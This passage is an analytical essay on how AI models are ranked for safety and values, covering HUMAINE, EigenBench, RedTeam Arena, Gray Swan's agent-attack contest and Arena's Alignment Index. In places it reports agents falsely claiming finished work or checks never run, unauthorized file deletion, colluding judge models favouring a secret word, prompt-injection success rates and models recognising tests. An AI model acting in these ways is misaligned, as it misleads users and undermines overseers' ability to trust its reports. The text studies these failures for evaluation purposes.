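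A later report, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, gives some support to the explanation based on prompts. In about 17% of decisive votes, at least one of the specific verdicts went against the participant's overall choice. When the trust verdict conflicted, the conversation tended to be about health, law, relationships or religion. People evidently can separate trust from general preference when trust is relevant to the subject, though this doesn't show that their judgements were correct.

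Researchers could test the explanations. If ordinary prompts cause most of the ties, ties should become much rarer in conversations that involve a real risk. If participants can't judge, ties should remain common even when researchers plant an answer they know to be dangerous. Separate buttons for "both safe", "both unsafe", "doesn't apply" and "can't tell" would also help, because HUMAINE's tie button covers all four.

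### What the decisive verdicts measure

The trust question also combines reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so one participant may vote for the model with better sources and another for the one that refused a risky request. A model could win because people found it reliable, even if it gave more dangerous help than its rivals.

The five verdicts aren't fully independent either. Prolific found that a single factor explains 65% of the variation across them (the share of ties is the same only by coincidence). It interprets this as a halo effect, in which people who prefer a model overall tend to favour it on the specific questions. Some decisive verdicts on trust may therefore mostly reflect which model the participant liked.

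A representative panel also doesn't remove the reward for flattery. Prolific had a language model score the sycophancy of the answers and compared those scores with people's choices. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, an answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 12% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 20 Elo points. Achieving the user's goal mattered more, with 28% higher odds for a one-standard-deviation advantage.

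First place on trust was uncertain because so few verdicts were decisive. In September 2025, Prolific reported that Grok 3 was slightly ahead and warned that the measure was noisy. The published paper, which covers one more model and about 12% more comparisons, ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first.

A few weeks after Google released Gemini 3, VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's "trust score" on HUMAINE had risen to 69%, from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are probabilities of ranking first. The article explains that the 69% is a probability, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 69% of users trusted the model. If only two models were compared, a lead of just half a standard error would give the leader a 69% chance of being ahead. With more rivals, the lead would have to be larger. Either way, the score doesn't measure how often the model gave unsafe answers.

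### Disagreement between groups

Age divided participants more than ethnicity or politics did. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of the same age. It ranked fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons in that age group.

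Some of this movement is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But noise should affect the ethnic and political groups too, so it doesn't easily explain why age stands out.

Petrova and colleagues don't give a separate figure for disagreement about trust, and the data would barely support a detailed one. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons. If 65% of the trust verdicts in every group were ties, each group would have about two decisive verdicts per pair of models. The Bayesian fit can use votes from other groups, but it can't reveal a disagreement that the votes are too sparse to show.

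Prolific's later analysis found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. This is compatible with the finding about age, because younger and older voters can rank two models in opposite orders even when age barely helps predict an individual's choice. Suppose 55% of younger voters prefer model A to model B, and 55% of older voters prefer B. A then leads by 35 Elo points among younger voters and trails by 35 among older ones, but if the two groups are equal in size, age explains just 1% of the variation in votes.

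### How one ranking can misrepresent a minority

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, uses an invented population to show how averaging can hide a minority's preferences. In this population, 60% of voters rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse, so every battle splits 60 to 40. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models from a to f and puts f about 118 points behind a on the chess scale. Minority users who try only the top three will find their three least favourite models.

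In a safety ranking, f might be the most cautious model, and the minority might be parents choosing a chatbot for their children. The published order would put their first choice last of the six.

Nobody can tell from the pairwise results that this minority exists. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population whose votes also split 60 to 40 in every pairing, but in which everyone's favourite is among a, b and c. To distinguish the two populations, an arena would need either several votes from each person or a record of each voter's group.

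### Rankings that represent large minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues still produce a ranking, but they want it to be locally stable. The top k models are locally stable if no model outside them is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of users. In the example, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the Bradley-Terry top three is not locally stable. Moving f up to second place fixes this, because everyone's favourite is then in the top two.

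The method first chooses a few models that represent many users well. It then sets those users aside, chooses more models for the remaining users, and repeats this until the group reaches the required size. One version of the ranking joins groups of increasing size, so that even the top few models suit different kinds of users.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than local stability. For a group of k models, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to slightly more than 16/k, and for a full ranking the limit is four times as high. The limit for a ranking is above 100% unless k is greater than 64, so the guarantee doesn't constrain the top ten, which is the part most people read.

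The method did much better in simulations. It needs to choose which models each user compares next, which past votes don't allow, so the researchers used LMArena's 2025 release to build an artificial population whose preferences clustered around 20 categories of prompt. The Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability in its top four and top five when the clusters were tight, and in its top five when they were looser. The new rankings were stable at every length. But the clusters represented tasks such as coding, so the simulation doesn't show how often people's disagreements about safety would cause the same problem.

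Using the method on a real arena would require more comparisons from each voter, because the number per person grows roughly in proportion to k. Chatbot Arena's users typically cast only a few votes each.

### Lotteries in place of an order

Khalaf and colleagues replace the ranking with a lottery, which assigns each model a probability of selection. A model drawn from a maximal lottery will, on average, win at least half of its battles against any rival. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all by the same margin, each gets a probability of one third. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of one.

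The second case is a problem for minorities. In the six-model example, a beats every rival 60 to 40, so the maximal lottery always selects a. Khalaf and colleagues also show that a small shift in the mix of voters can change the lottery considerably.

They therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the win rate in the worst case across a range of possible voter mixes. At its most cautious setting, it protects each group as if that group were the whole population. These are the results for the six-model example:

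| Method | Output | Result for the 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | a, b, c, d, e, f | Their favourite is last |
| Locally stable ranking | a, f, then the rest | Their favourite is in the top two |
| Maximal lottery | Always a | They always get their least favourite |
| Robust lottery | a or f, with equal probability | They get their favourite half the time |

With the robust lottery, the selected model wins at least 25% of its battles in each group, whatever the opponent. If model a were always selected, it would lose every minority vote against any other model. No lottery can guarantee more than 50%, since its opponent could be an identical lottery.

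Khalaf and colleagues also prove that adding weaker copies of a model does not change the other models' probabilities. This property would block attacks that add copies of a convenient opponent.

They tested the lotteries on real votes, using 80% to calculate the probabilities and the rest to check them. They grouped LMArena's votes by prompt language and HUMAINE's by ethnicity. In both datasets, more robust lotteries raised win rates in the worst-served groups and lowered them modestly in the best-served ones. On LMArena, they also reduced the drop in win rate between the first set of votes and the second from about 6 percentage points to 2.

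Their evidence for particular disagreements is weaker. Language groups disagreed most about Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. People writing in English preferred Claude, while those writing in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred Gemini. But the Chinese group cast only five votes on that pair, the Russian group ten and the Polish group 17. The researchers also didn't analyse votes on safety separately.

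Both methods protect a large group of voters regardless of what they want. If 40% of voters favour f because it explains how to make explosives, a locally stable ranking puts f near the top, and the robust lottery selects it half the time. That may be acceptable when people disagree about tone or length, but a safety ranking has to account for people outside the group who might be harmed.

### Whether to average, report or overrule

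Averaging is practical because a developer usually has to choose one default behaviour for everyone. Pooling all the votes also gives the most precise estimate, and census weights make each adult count about equally. Averaging works well when disagreements are small or when no group faces much more risk than another.

Pairwise voting works badly when the harm falls on a few people. Suppose a new model encourages dangerous dieting in people with eating disorders, who make up 2% of voters and always vote against it. If the other 98% prefer it 52% of the time, it still wins 51% of its battles. Local stability wouldn't protect this group either, because a group of 2% is large enough to count only in lists of more than 50 models.

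Reporting results by group can expose such a problem only if the arena has defined the right group. HUMAINE's youngest age group starts at 18, and none of its 22 groups is based on health or on having children. Dividing the sample more finely soon leaves too little data in each group. The British sample, for example, has only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. Demographics are also only weakly linked to individual judgement, so a 60-year-old may be badly served by the model that other people over 55 prefer.

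Experts have the best claim to overrule voters when the disagreement is about facts. If most people think a dose is safe and pharmacologists know that it isn't, more votes won't help. Prolific seems to accept some need for expert review. According to its *Leaderboards*, practising clinicians in the HUMAINE Health project check the advice that the public judges, and a separate leaderboard scores models' behaviour in 904 scenarios.

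Expertise is less decisive when people disagree about values. A doctor can estimate the risk of fasting for three days but has no special authority over whether an adult may take that risk. People can also agree on every fact about a joke and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it. In these cases, the experts' age or religion might influence their verdict as much as their training does, and overruling the public would mainly replace one set of values with another.

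An arena could let experts exclude models that fail on questions of fact, then report how each group ranks the others. In the six-model example, experts might find that model a, the majority's favourite, recommends dangerous doses. If they excluded it, the majority's first choice would be b and the minority's would still be f. The arena would need to average the groups' votes only if everyone had to use the same model.

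## Arenas built for safety and values: TSArena, EigenBench and red-teaming competitions

Most of HUMAINE's verdicts on trust, ethics and safety were ties, probably in part because everyday conversations seldom give a model the chance to do anything dangerous. TSArena (The Safety Arena) instead sends two models the same adversarial prompt, such as a request for medical advice that could hurt someone. Visitors see both answers without the models' names and vote on which model handled the situation better.

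### TSArena's votes on adversarial prompts

The prompts cover 12 categories, including jailbreak resistance, self-harm, financial fraud, truthfulness and balanced judgment. TSArena's makers wanted an alternative to developers testing their own models. They chose votes because a comparison can reveal differences between two answers that would both pass a pass-or-fail test.

On Chatbot Arena, the person who votes on a refusal is usually the one whose request the model refused. TSArena's voters compare answers to a prompt the site supplies, so they have less reason to resent a refusal. But each voter still has to decide what counts as a good response. If a prompt asks about mixing two drugs, one voter may want a refusal and another clear advice on the risks. TSArena's makers also worry that voters will reward a refusal that sounds confident over a more thoughtful answer.

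An overall score would depend heavily on the mix of categories. A model that refuses everything should do well on harm refusal and badly on balanced judgment. When the makers described the site, they did not weight votes or use expert reviewers, so a clumsy answer to a professional question could count as much as a dangerous one about self-harm.

They reported 500 battles but no scores. Suppose each battle produced one vote and the site had only eight models, about the minimum given the companies it covers. Each model would then have 125 votes and an uncertainty of about 61 Elo points either way. Each pair would have about 18 votes, or one or two per category. These votes might be enough to identify a very unsafe model, but not to rank several careful ones. A ranking based on so few votes would also be easy to manipulate. At the rate found in simulations on LMArena's data, about ten false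 votes could move a model two or three places.

The earlier *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) also included an interactive arena, as part of a leaderboard that balanced safety against capability to encourage developers to improve both. Votes in TSArena concern only safety, which makes a win easier to interpret.

### How EigenBench turns models into judges

Human votes are slow to collect. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, had language models do the voting. The researchers wrote lists of criteria, which they call constitutions, for kindness, conservatism and deep ecology (an environmental philosophy). One of the eight criteria for kindness prefers the answer that seems motivated by "actual caring rather than performative concern". The method has five steps:

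1. Two models answer a question, usually one from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, without seeing the constitution.
2. A judge from the same group of models comments on each answer, then chooses the better one on each criterion or calls a tie. It doesn't know which models wrote the answers.
3. The judge compares the answers again in the opposite order. If its two choices contradict each other, both count as ties.
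4. A Bradley-Terry fit with Davidson's term for ties estimates how strong each model is in the eyes of each judge.
5. The researchers turn these strengths into a matrix of trust and use its leading eigenvector as the final scores.

The fit in step 4 gives each judge a "lens", a list of numbers for how much weight it puts on different aspects of the constitution. Each model gets a "disposition", a list of how strongly its answers show those aspects. To get model j's strength according to judge i, the fit multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the products and takes the exponential:

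s(i, j) = e^(lens of i · disposition of j)

For a judge with the lens (1, 0.5), a model with the disposition (0.4, 0.2) has a strength of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Because strength depends on the judge's lens, judges can rank the same models differently, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit doesn't allow.

Judge i's trust in model j is roughly the chance that the judge would pick j's answer as the best if it saw every model's answer. Without ties, this is s(i, j) divided by the sum of the strengths judge i gives all models. Each judge's trust adds up to 1 across the models.

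The last step decides how much each judge counts. Chang and colleagues assume that a kinder model is also a better judge of kindness, so they weight each judge by its own score. If t(i) is the score of model i and T(i, j) is its trust in model j, the scores must satisfy

t(j) = t(1) × T(1, j) + t(2) × T(2, j) + … + t(N) × T(N, j)

This looks circular, but it has exactly one solution once the scores are scaled to add up to 1. Starting with equal weights and applying the formula repeatedly leads to it. Here is an invented case with three models:

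| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Judge C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.267 |
| Final score | 0.406 | 0.359 | 0.234 |

With equal weights, A and B tie. C has the lowest average, so its judgments count for less in the next round. Because C ranks B above A, this raises A's score to 0.393, and it settles at 0.406. The final scores satisfy the formula, since 0.5 × 0.406 + 0.5 × 0.359 + 0.1 × 0.234 equals 0.406 after rounding.

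Another way to picture the scoring is a panel of models with a rotating chair, where each chair appoints the model it thinks gave the best answer as the next chair. A model's score is the share of time it spends as chair. The researchers convert each share to an Elo score with the formula 1500 + 400 × log10(N × t), where N is the number of models and t is the model's share. This gives A 1534 points, B 1513 and C 1439.

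### What the kindness scores measure

Chang and colleagues ran the method on eight models, with about 30,000 comparisons for each constitution.

| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 |
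| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first in HUMAINE and in an analysis of LMArena's pooled votes from 2025, so the kindness score may partly measure general quality. General quality can't fully explain EigenBench's results, because the models' order changes with the constitution used. The rank correlation between kindness and deep ecology is about 0.69, and between kindness and conservatism it is about −0.42, but with eight models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

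The models' descriptions of themselves predicted these scores poorly. On a scale of 1 to 7 for kindness, Grok 4 rated itself 7 and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of the eight models, but Claude ranked three places above Grok.

The researchers instructed five models to adopt five personas each, such as "empathetic" and "corporate", and had the 25 combinations judge each other. The persona explained 79% of the variation in the scores and the underlying model 21%, so a developer could move its model a long way up a ranking of values by changing the system prompt.

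The choice of questions also affected the ranking. Grok 4 came fourth of five models on kindness with 1468 points when the questions came from r/AskReddit, but second with 1559 on prompts that volunteers had written for a chat assistant. Rewording the constitution mattered less. When five models each wrote their own version of the conservatism constitution, the standard deviation of each model's score across the versions was at most 16 points, and the judges did not appear to favor the model that had written the version.

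All these scores describe average behaviour. Chang and colleagues say that EigenBench doesn't test worst-case alignment, such as rare but catastrophic failures.

### How well the validation holds up

The researchers checked the model judges against seven people, including some of the authors, who each judged about 50 scenarios on the eight criteria for kindness. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their trust scores for each model. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. They concluded that models approximate human judgements about as well as people approximate each other's.

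Their formula for the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Leaving out those seven zeros raises the average to about 0.37, so the models look closer to people than people are to one another. This probably reflects noise more than good judgement, because each person supplied few votes, and two noisy sets of scores usually differ more than a noisy set and a precise one.

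The distances are also large compared with the differences between the models. A judge who trusted all eight models equally would be only about 0.19 away from the final kindness scores. Averaging over judges narrows the spread of those scores, so this comparison is somewhat harsh, but the check still doesn't show that people would put the eight models in the same order.

A second check used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without the key, yet EigenBench put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their test scores. Most of that success came from separating strong models from weak ones. Among the nine models that scored best on the test, EigenBench reversed 11 of 36 pairs, and the model it ranked first had come fourth.

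Success on science questions may not carry over to values. Models that answer a physics question correctly agree with each other, while models that get it wrong may err in different ways, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. But judges that share a mistaken preference also agree, and the method cannot distinguish that from agreement on a correct answer.

Suppose that in the invented three-model case, A and B like flattery and C doesn't. C's influence then falls from a third to 23% because A and B dislike its answers. Weighting judges by their scores strengthens the majority's taste, whether or not it is good. This is a realistic worry for kindness, since the typical model in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues sided with users much more often than people did.

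The assumption behind the weights is also less convincing for safety and honesty. Chang and colleagues concede that a plainspoken model may not be a better judge of plain speaking. Likewise, an honest model needn't be good at catching another model's lies, and a model that refuses too much may judge only refusals to be safe. In earlier tests, two model judges were more lenient than human voters towards ethical refusals.

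The researchers also tested collusion by adding up to five copies of a model instructed to put a secret word in its answers and to favour answers containing it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, while the three honest participants kept roughly the same scores relative to each other. The copies didn't always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that more obedient ones would dominate the ranking once they formed a majority.

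One safeguard the method allows is reserving a fixed share of the weight for human judges. If people held 30%, for instance, colluding models could control at most 70%, however many there were. In their ICLR 2026 presentation, Chang and colleagues also describe ValueArena, a site where visitors can compare answers to find the model that shares their values. They also plan a version of the method that needs less computation, because each comparison now takes five calls to a model.

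### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model judge may favour its own answers even when the names are hidden, because it recognizes its own style or prefers the kind of answer it would give. In September 2026, Arena reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If people chose a model's answers in half of its battles, that would mean the model chose them in 85%. Arena built its business on human votes, so it has an interest in this result, but Feng and colleagues had also found in their medical comparison that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

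EigenBench's sampling rule lets a judge rule on its own answers, so self-preference could affect the scores. If eight models were equally kind, and seven judged fairly while one picked itself in 85% of the battles where it judged its own answers, the biased model would receive 18% of the total trust score instead of 12.5%, ignoring ties. It would lead the others by about 80 points, while the kindness scores of the actual eight models span only 116 points. Differences in bias between judges distort the ranking; if all eight favoured themselves equally, the effect would cancel out.

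Some self-preference is also justified, because a strong model often did write the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) tested this on tasks with objectively correct answers, and found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers matched better performance. The preference was harmful when a judge favoured its own wrong answer. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to favour their own answer. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

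That evidence is only partly reassuring for a ranking of values, because a researcher can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own solution to an equation, but not whether it was right to find its own answer kinder. Arena's comparison with human voters doesn't resolve this either, since people have their own biases and a judge could differ from them because it is more accurate.

A simple remedy would be to drop every battle that includes the judge's own answer. Judges might still favour related models, but probably not by much. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. A judge's character shifted its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. The shifts may be harder to remove than the favouritism, because developers now train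 their models' characters deliberately and every judge has one.

### RedTeam Arena's games between players and models

In a red-teaming competition, a player tries to make a model break a rule and either succeeds or fails, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) opened with a game called Bad Words, in which players tried to get models to say a particular word. Thousands of people took part.

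LMSYS rated the players, the models and the prompts together. It treated each round as a game between a player on one side and a model with its prompt on the other:

P(player wins) = e^p / (e^p + e^(m + q))

Here p is the player's skill, m is the model's resistance and q is the difficulty of the prompt. If m is 0.3 and q is 0.2, a player with a skill of 0.5 wins half the time. If m rises to 1.3, the same player wins 27% of the time. After each round, the scores change the way chess ratings do.

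LMSYS's method rates models and prompts separately, which greatly reduces the data it needs. With 20 models and 50 prompts, it needs 70 ratings, whereas treating every combination as its own opponent would require 1,000. It can also show whether a model lost because it was easy to persuade or because the prompt was easy. The method accounts for the attacker's skill, so a model's rating drops less after a loss to an expert than after a loss to a beginner.

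But the game measured how well models resist persuasion, and saying a rude word does little harm. LMSYS wrote that easily persuaded models "are not worse", just more controllable, which may be good or bad depending on the use. The game might even rank models in the opposite order from Chatbot Arena on some prompts, since Chatbot Arena voters penalize refusals.

### Gray Swan's contest and its success rates

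The largest public red-teaming competition up to that time used more serious targets. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and Zou, Lin and colleagues report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 unnamed AI agents, which are models that can take actions with tools. The attacks took place in 44 simulated settings, such as one where the agent was a medical assistant with access to patients' records.

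Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. To compare models, the researchers used the share of user sessions that ended in a violation, which averaged 12.7%. A session could evidently include several attempts, about 3.7 on average if the two figures cover the same data.

| Kind of violation | Attack by the user | Attack through outside data | All sessions |
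|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a harmful objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Attacks that reached the agent through third-party data, such as an email or a web page, succeeded nearly five times as often as attacks typed by the user. Comparing chat answers would miss most of this risk, because the user may never see the text that misled the agent.

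Attackers succeeded least often against Claude models. Models averaged roughly 22,000 sessions each, so sampling error is unlikely to explain large gaps between them. That many independent sessions would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point for a rate of 12.7%, though sessions by the same people aren't independent.

The success rates aren't adjusted for who attacked each model or how. The organizers added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest, after participants had had weeks of practice, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated its rate. In LMSYS's formula, a player whose skill is one point below a model's combined strength wins 27% of the time, while a player whose skill equals it wins 50%. Two equally resistant models could therefore get very different success rates if one faced more skilled players. Applying LMSYS's kind of fit to Gray Swan's data would rank the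 models more fairly.

The mix of attacks matters in the same way. At the contest's average rates, attacks on a model would have a success rate of 12.1% if 30% of its sessions used outside data and 18.5% if 60% did.

The judging was more independent than in a developer's own test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the contest, but the UK and US government institutes coordinated the evaluation. An automated AI judge made the first decision, and human experts handled appeals. Participants would mainly have appealed rejections, so the human review probably corrected wrongly rejected attempts more often than wrongly accepted ones. Even so, it is much easier for a model judge to decide whether an agent disclosed a record than to decide which of two answers is kinder.

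Unlike Elo scores, success rates have a zero. Claude models did best, but attackers still succeeded against every model on every target behaviour.

To compare models on the same attacks, the researchers selected 4,700 successful ones and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. A single attempt produced violations on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. After ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Differences between models shrink when an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 20 succeeds against one model and one in 100 against another, and attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 99% chance of breaking the first and a 63% chance of breaking the second. After 500 attempts, the chances are about 100% and 99%.

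Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between this order of models and their size or capability, which they measured with GPQA scores. For instance, o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks. A ranking by general quality would therefore be a poor substitute for such a contest.

The results of Gray Swan's contest can't be compared directly with EigenBench's kindness scores, because at least five of EigenBench's eight models came out after the contest ended. But clinicians on MOOVE graded some of the models in the contest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet belonged to the most resistant family in the contest, while Llama 3.3 70B was among the most vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. The clinicians graded Llama as more harmless than Claude, perhaps largely because Claude also had to read electrocardiograms. Both results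 could also be right, because resisting an attacker and giving safe advice to an honest doctor are different abilities.

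## Arena's Alignment Index and the move from votes to recorded behaviour

Gray Swan's contest scored agents on what they did, not on which answer people preferred. Arena had ranked chat models by votes since 2023, but in 2026 it added an automated fact check to the votes, then began ranking models on their conduct while they worked for real users.

### Fact-checking the battles

On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced an optional factuality setting on its text and search leaderboards, because checking claims by hand is slow and votes may miss errors. Arena samples battles at random, breaks each answer into separate claims, and keeps only those that can be checked on the web. It would keep a claim about the US president's age, for example, but drop an opinion about the president's performance. Search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates the estimates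 against a set of verified claims.

Each checked battle produces a result between 0 and 1:

result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

Here a and b are the average probabilities of truth for the two answers. T controls how much a given gap counts, and Arena sets it so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Votes are wins, losses or ties, so many of the results must be close to 0 or 1 to vary as much. An answer that is moderately more accurate can therefore get nearly full credit for a win.

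Arena labelled over 2 million claims from roughly 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, 87% of claims were true, and answers averaged five claims. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, which would lower that share, but users evidently see false claims often.

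When only one of the two answers makes checkable claims, the battle is a tie if those claims are mostly true and a loss for that answer if they are false. A model that admits ignorance therefore can't lose on factuality. Chatbot Arena's voters seldom preferred such admissions to ordinary answers, so this rule offsets a bias in the votes.

Arena then fits one score per model to both kinds of result, by minimizing

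0.75 × (misfit to the votes) + 0.25 × (misfit to the factuality results)

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. Suppose model A wins 55% of the votes against model B but averages only 0.40 on factuality. If each misfit is an average per battle and the penalty is negligible, A's combined win rate is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 51.25%. That cuts its lead from 35 Elo points to 9. If its factuality result fell below 0.35, A would drop behind B.

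Arena says the 25% weight on factuality makes it essentially impossible for an unfactual model to rank first. That is plausible when the vote is close. A model that wins 51% of votes against its nearest rival loses its lead once its factuality result drops below 0.47, but one that wins 60% could stay ahead with a result as low as 0.20.

### Which models moved, and what the check misses

OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level as Arena increased the weight on factuality, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 dropped sharply. Newer versions weren't always more factual. The Gemini 2.5 models were still the most factual Gemini models, and Grok 4.1 was much less factual than Grok 4, though later versions recovered.

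Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. This evidence is much broader than the few hundred battles that Berkeley students rechecked in 2024, and it fits their finding that voters reward accuracy a little but that a ranking by votes is a poor guide to which model gets its facts right.

The check averages over claims, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong date. It also can't catch omissions, the main source of severe errors in the NOHARM study of medical advice. Arena concedes in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that the verification is "very pedantic" and may score a helpful answer that is 90% true below a nearly empty one that is entirely true.

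Factuality also leaves out much of honesty. Arena gives the example of a model that says it ran all the tests and they passed, when it ran none. Checking that claim requires a record of what the model did, because no website can confirm or refute it.

### How Agent Arena compares models

Arena had been collecting such records since it opened Agent Mode, in which a model works through a task with tools such as web search and a command line. Arena launched a leaderboard for these agents on 4 June 2026. In one week, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks, and the agents made about 2 million tool calls. Coding was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research and planning.

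Nobody compares two answers here. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records how the session goes. Its estimate of a model's effect is

effect of model j = average outcome with j − average outcome across all models

where each model normally counts equally in the second term, however many sessions it handled. If models A, B and C complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points, even if A handled most of the sessions.

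With random assignment, one model gets harder work than another only by chance. The clinicians' platform MOOVE and Gray Swan's contest both lacked this protection. Models that join Agent Arena later may still face different tasks than earlier models did, so Arena gives recent sessions more weight.

The first leaderboard averaged five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user praised the work more than complained about it
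- whether the user accepted the agent's attempts to correct a mistake
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

Three of these depend on the user's reaction, so they can reward a false report of success. Arena noticed agents that left part of a job undone and presented it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Suppose two agents each finish 80 tasks out of 100. One admits that it failed the remaining 20, while the other claims to have finished them, and users believe half of those claims. Users would mark 80 successes for the honest agent and 90 for the bluffer. Averaged over five signals, that ten-point difference would add two points to the bluffer's overall score. Claude Opus 5 (+12.19%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (+10.86%) were 1.33 points apart on the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 13 August.

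### Ranking agents on their misconduct

Arena introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, with 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. The index covers three kinds of failure. An unauthorized action is something the agent did without permission, such as deleting a user's files. False attribution means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source. Deceptive completion means claiming to have done work that the agent didn't do. Arena found that even leading models claimed to have run checks they had never performed.

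Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which draws on TechCrunch's report.

The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. In that many sessions, a model that fails once in 100 would produce about 33 failures, while one that fails once in 10,000 would usually produce none. This is enough to tell the two apart, whereas pairwise votes would need tens of thousands of battles. But the index is still too small to reveal the rarest failures reliably. A model that wipes a user's disk once in 10,000 sessions would have about a 72% chance of never doing it in 3,300.

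Reading 90,000 sessions to identify failures would take 7,500 hours at five minutes each, so a language model presumably did most of the grading. Even a good grader can distort a count of rare events. Suppose an agent fails in 2% of sessions, and the grader catches 80% of those failures but also flags 1% of the clean sessions. It would flag about 2.6% of all sessions, and 38% of those flags would be false. Such errors would change the ranking if the grader misread some models' logs more often than others', and model judges are known to favour their own answers.

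Severity matters too, because without it a misattributed quotation and a deleted database would count the same. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate study of real transcripts, used a validated model judge to mark whether each behaviour was present, whether it was a "tough call" and whether it was severe. A behaviour was severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as destruction that is hard to reverse.

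Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose two agents each do something unauthorized in one of every 1,000 tool calls. If one makes 10 calls per session and the other makes 30, the first will fail in about 1% of its sessions and the second in about 3%, though the second may be getting more work done. Users can judge from a per-session rate how likely a job is to go wrong, but the rate isn't a pure measure of the model's character.

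On 18 November, Arena updated its method for agent leaderboards and introduced an Agent Arena Index. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) gave scores in points instead of percentages of improvement, with Claude Fable 5.2 first at 1,487. It listed four signals: task completion, praise versus complaints, steerability and reliability on the command line. Alignment had its own tab, so a developer choosing a coding agent from the Coding Index would have to look elsewhere to learn whether the agent deletes files or invents test results.

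### Tests that models recognize

Arena's main argument for using real sessions is that fixed tests stop working once models recognize them. It also argues that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe models are when people use them, according to the statement in Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*.

It is reasonable to worry that models will recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an alignment test has to establish what a model will do, while a capability test only has to establish what it can do. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the alignment test and still be dangerous. In some of its own simulated deployments, Anthropic found signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. It chose its main case studies from runs without such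 signs, but acknowledged that this doesn't rule out subtler awareness and that simulations never perfectly match real use.

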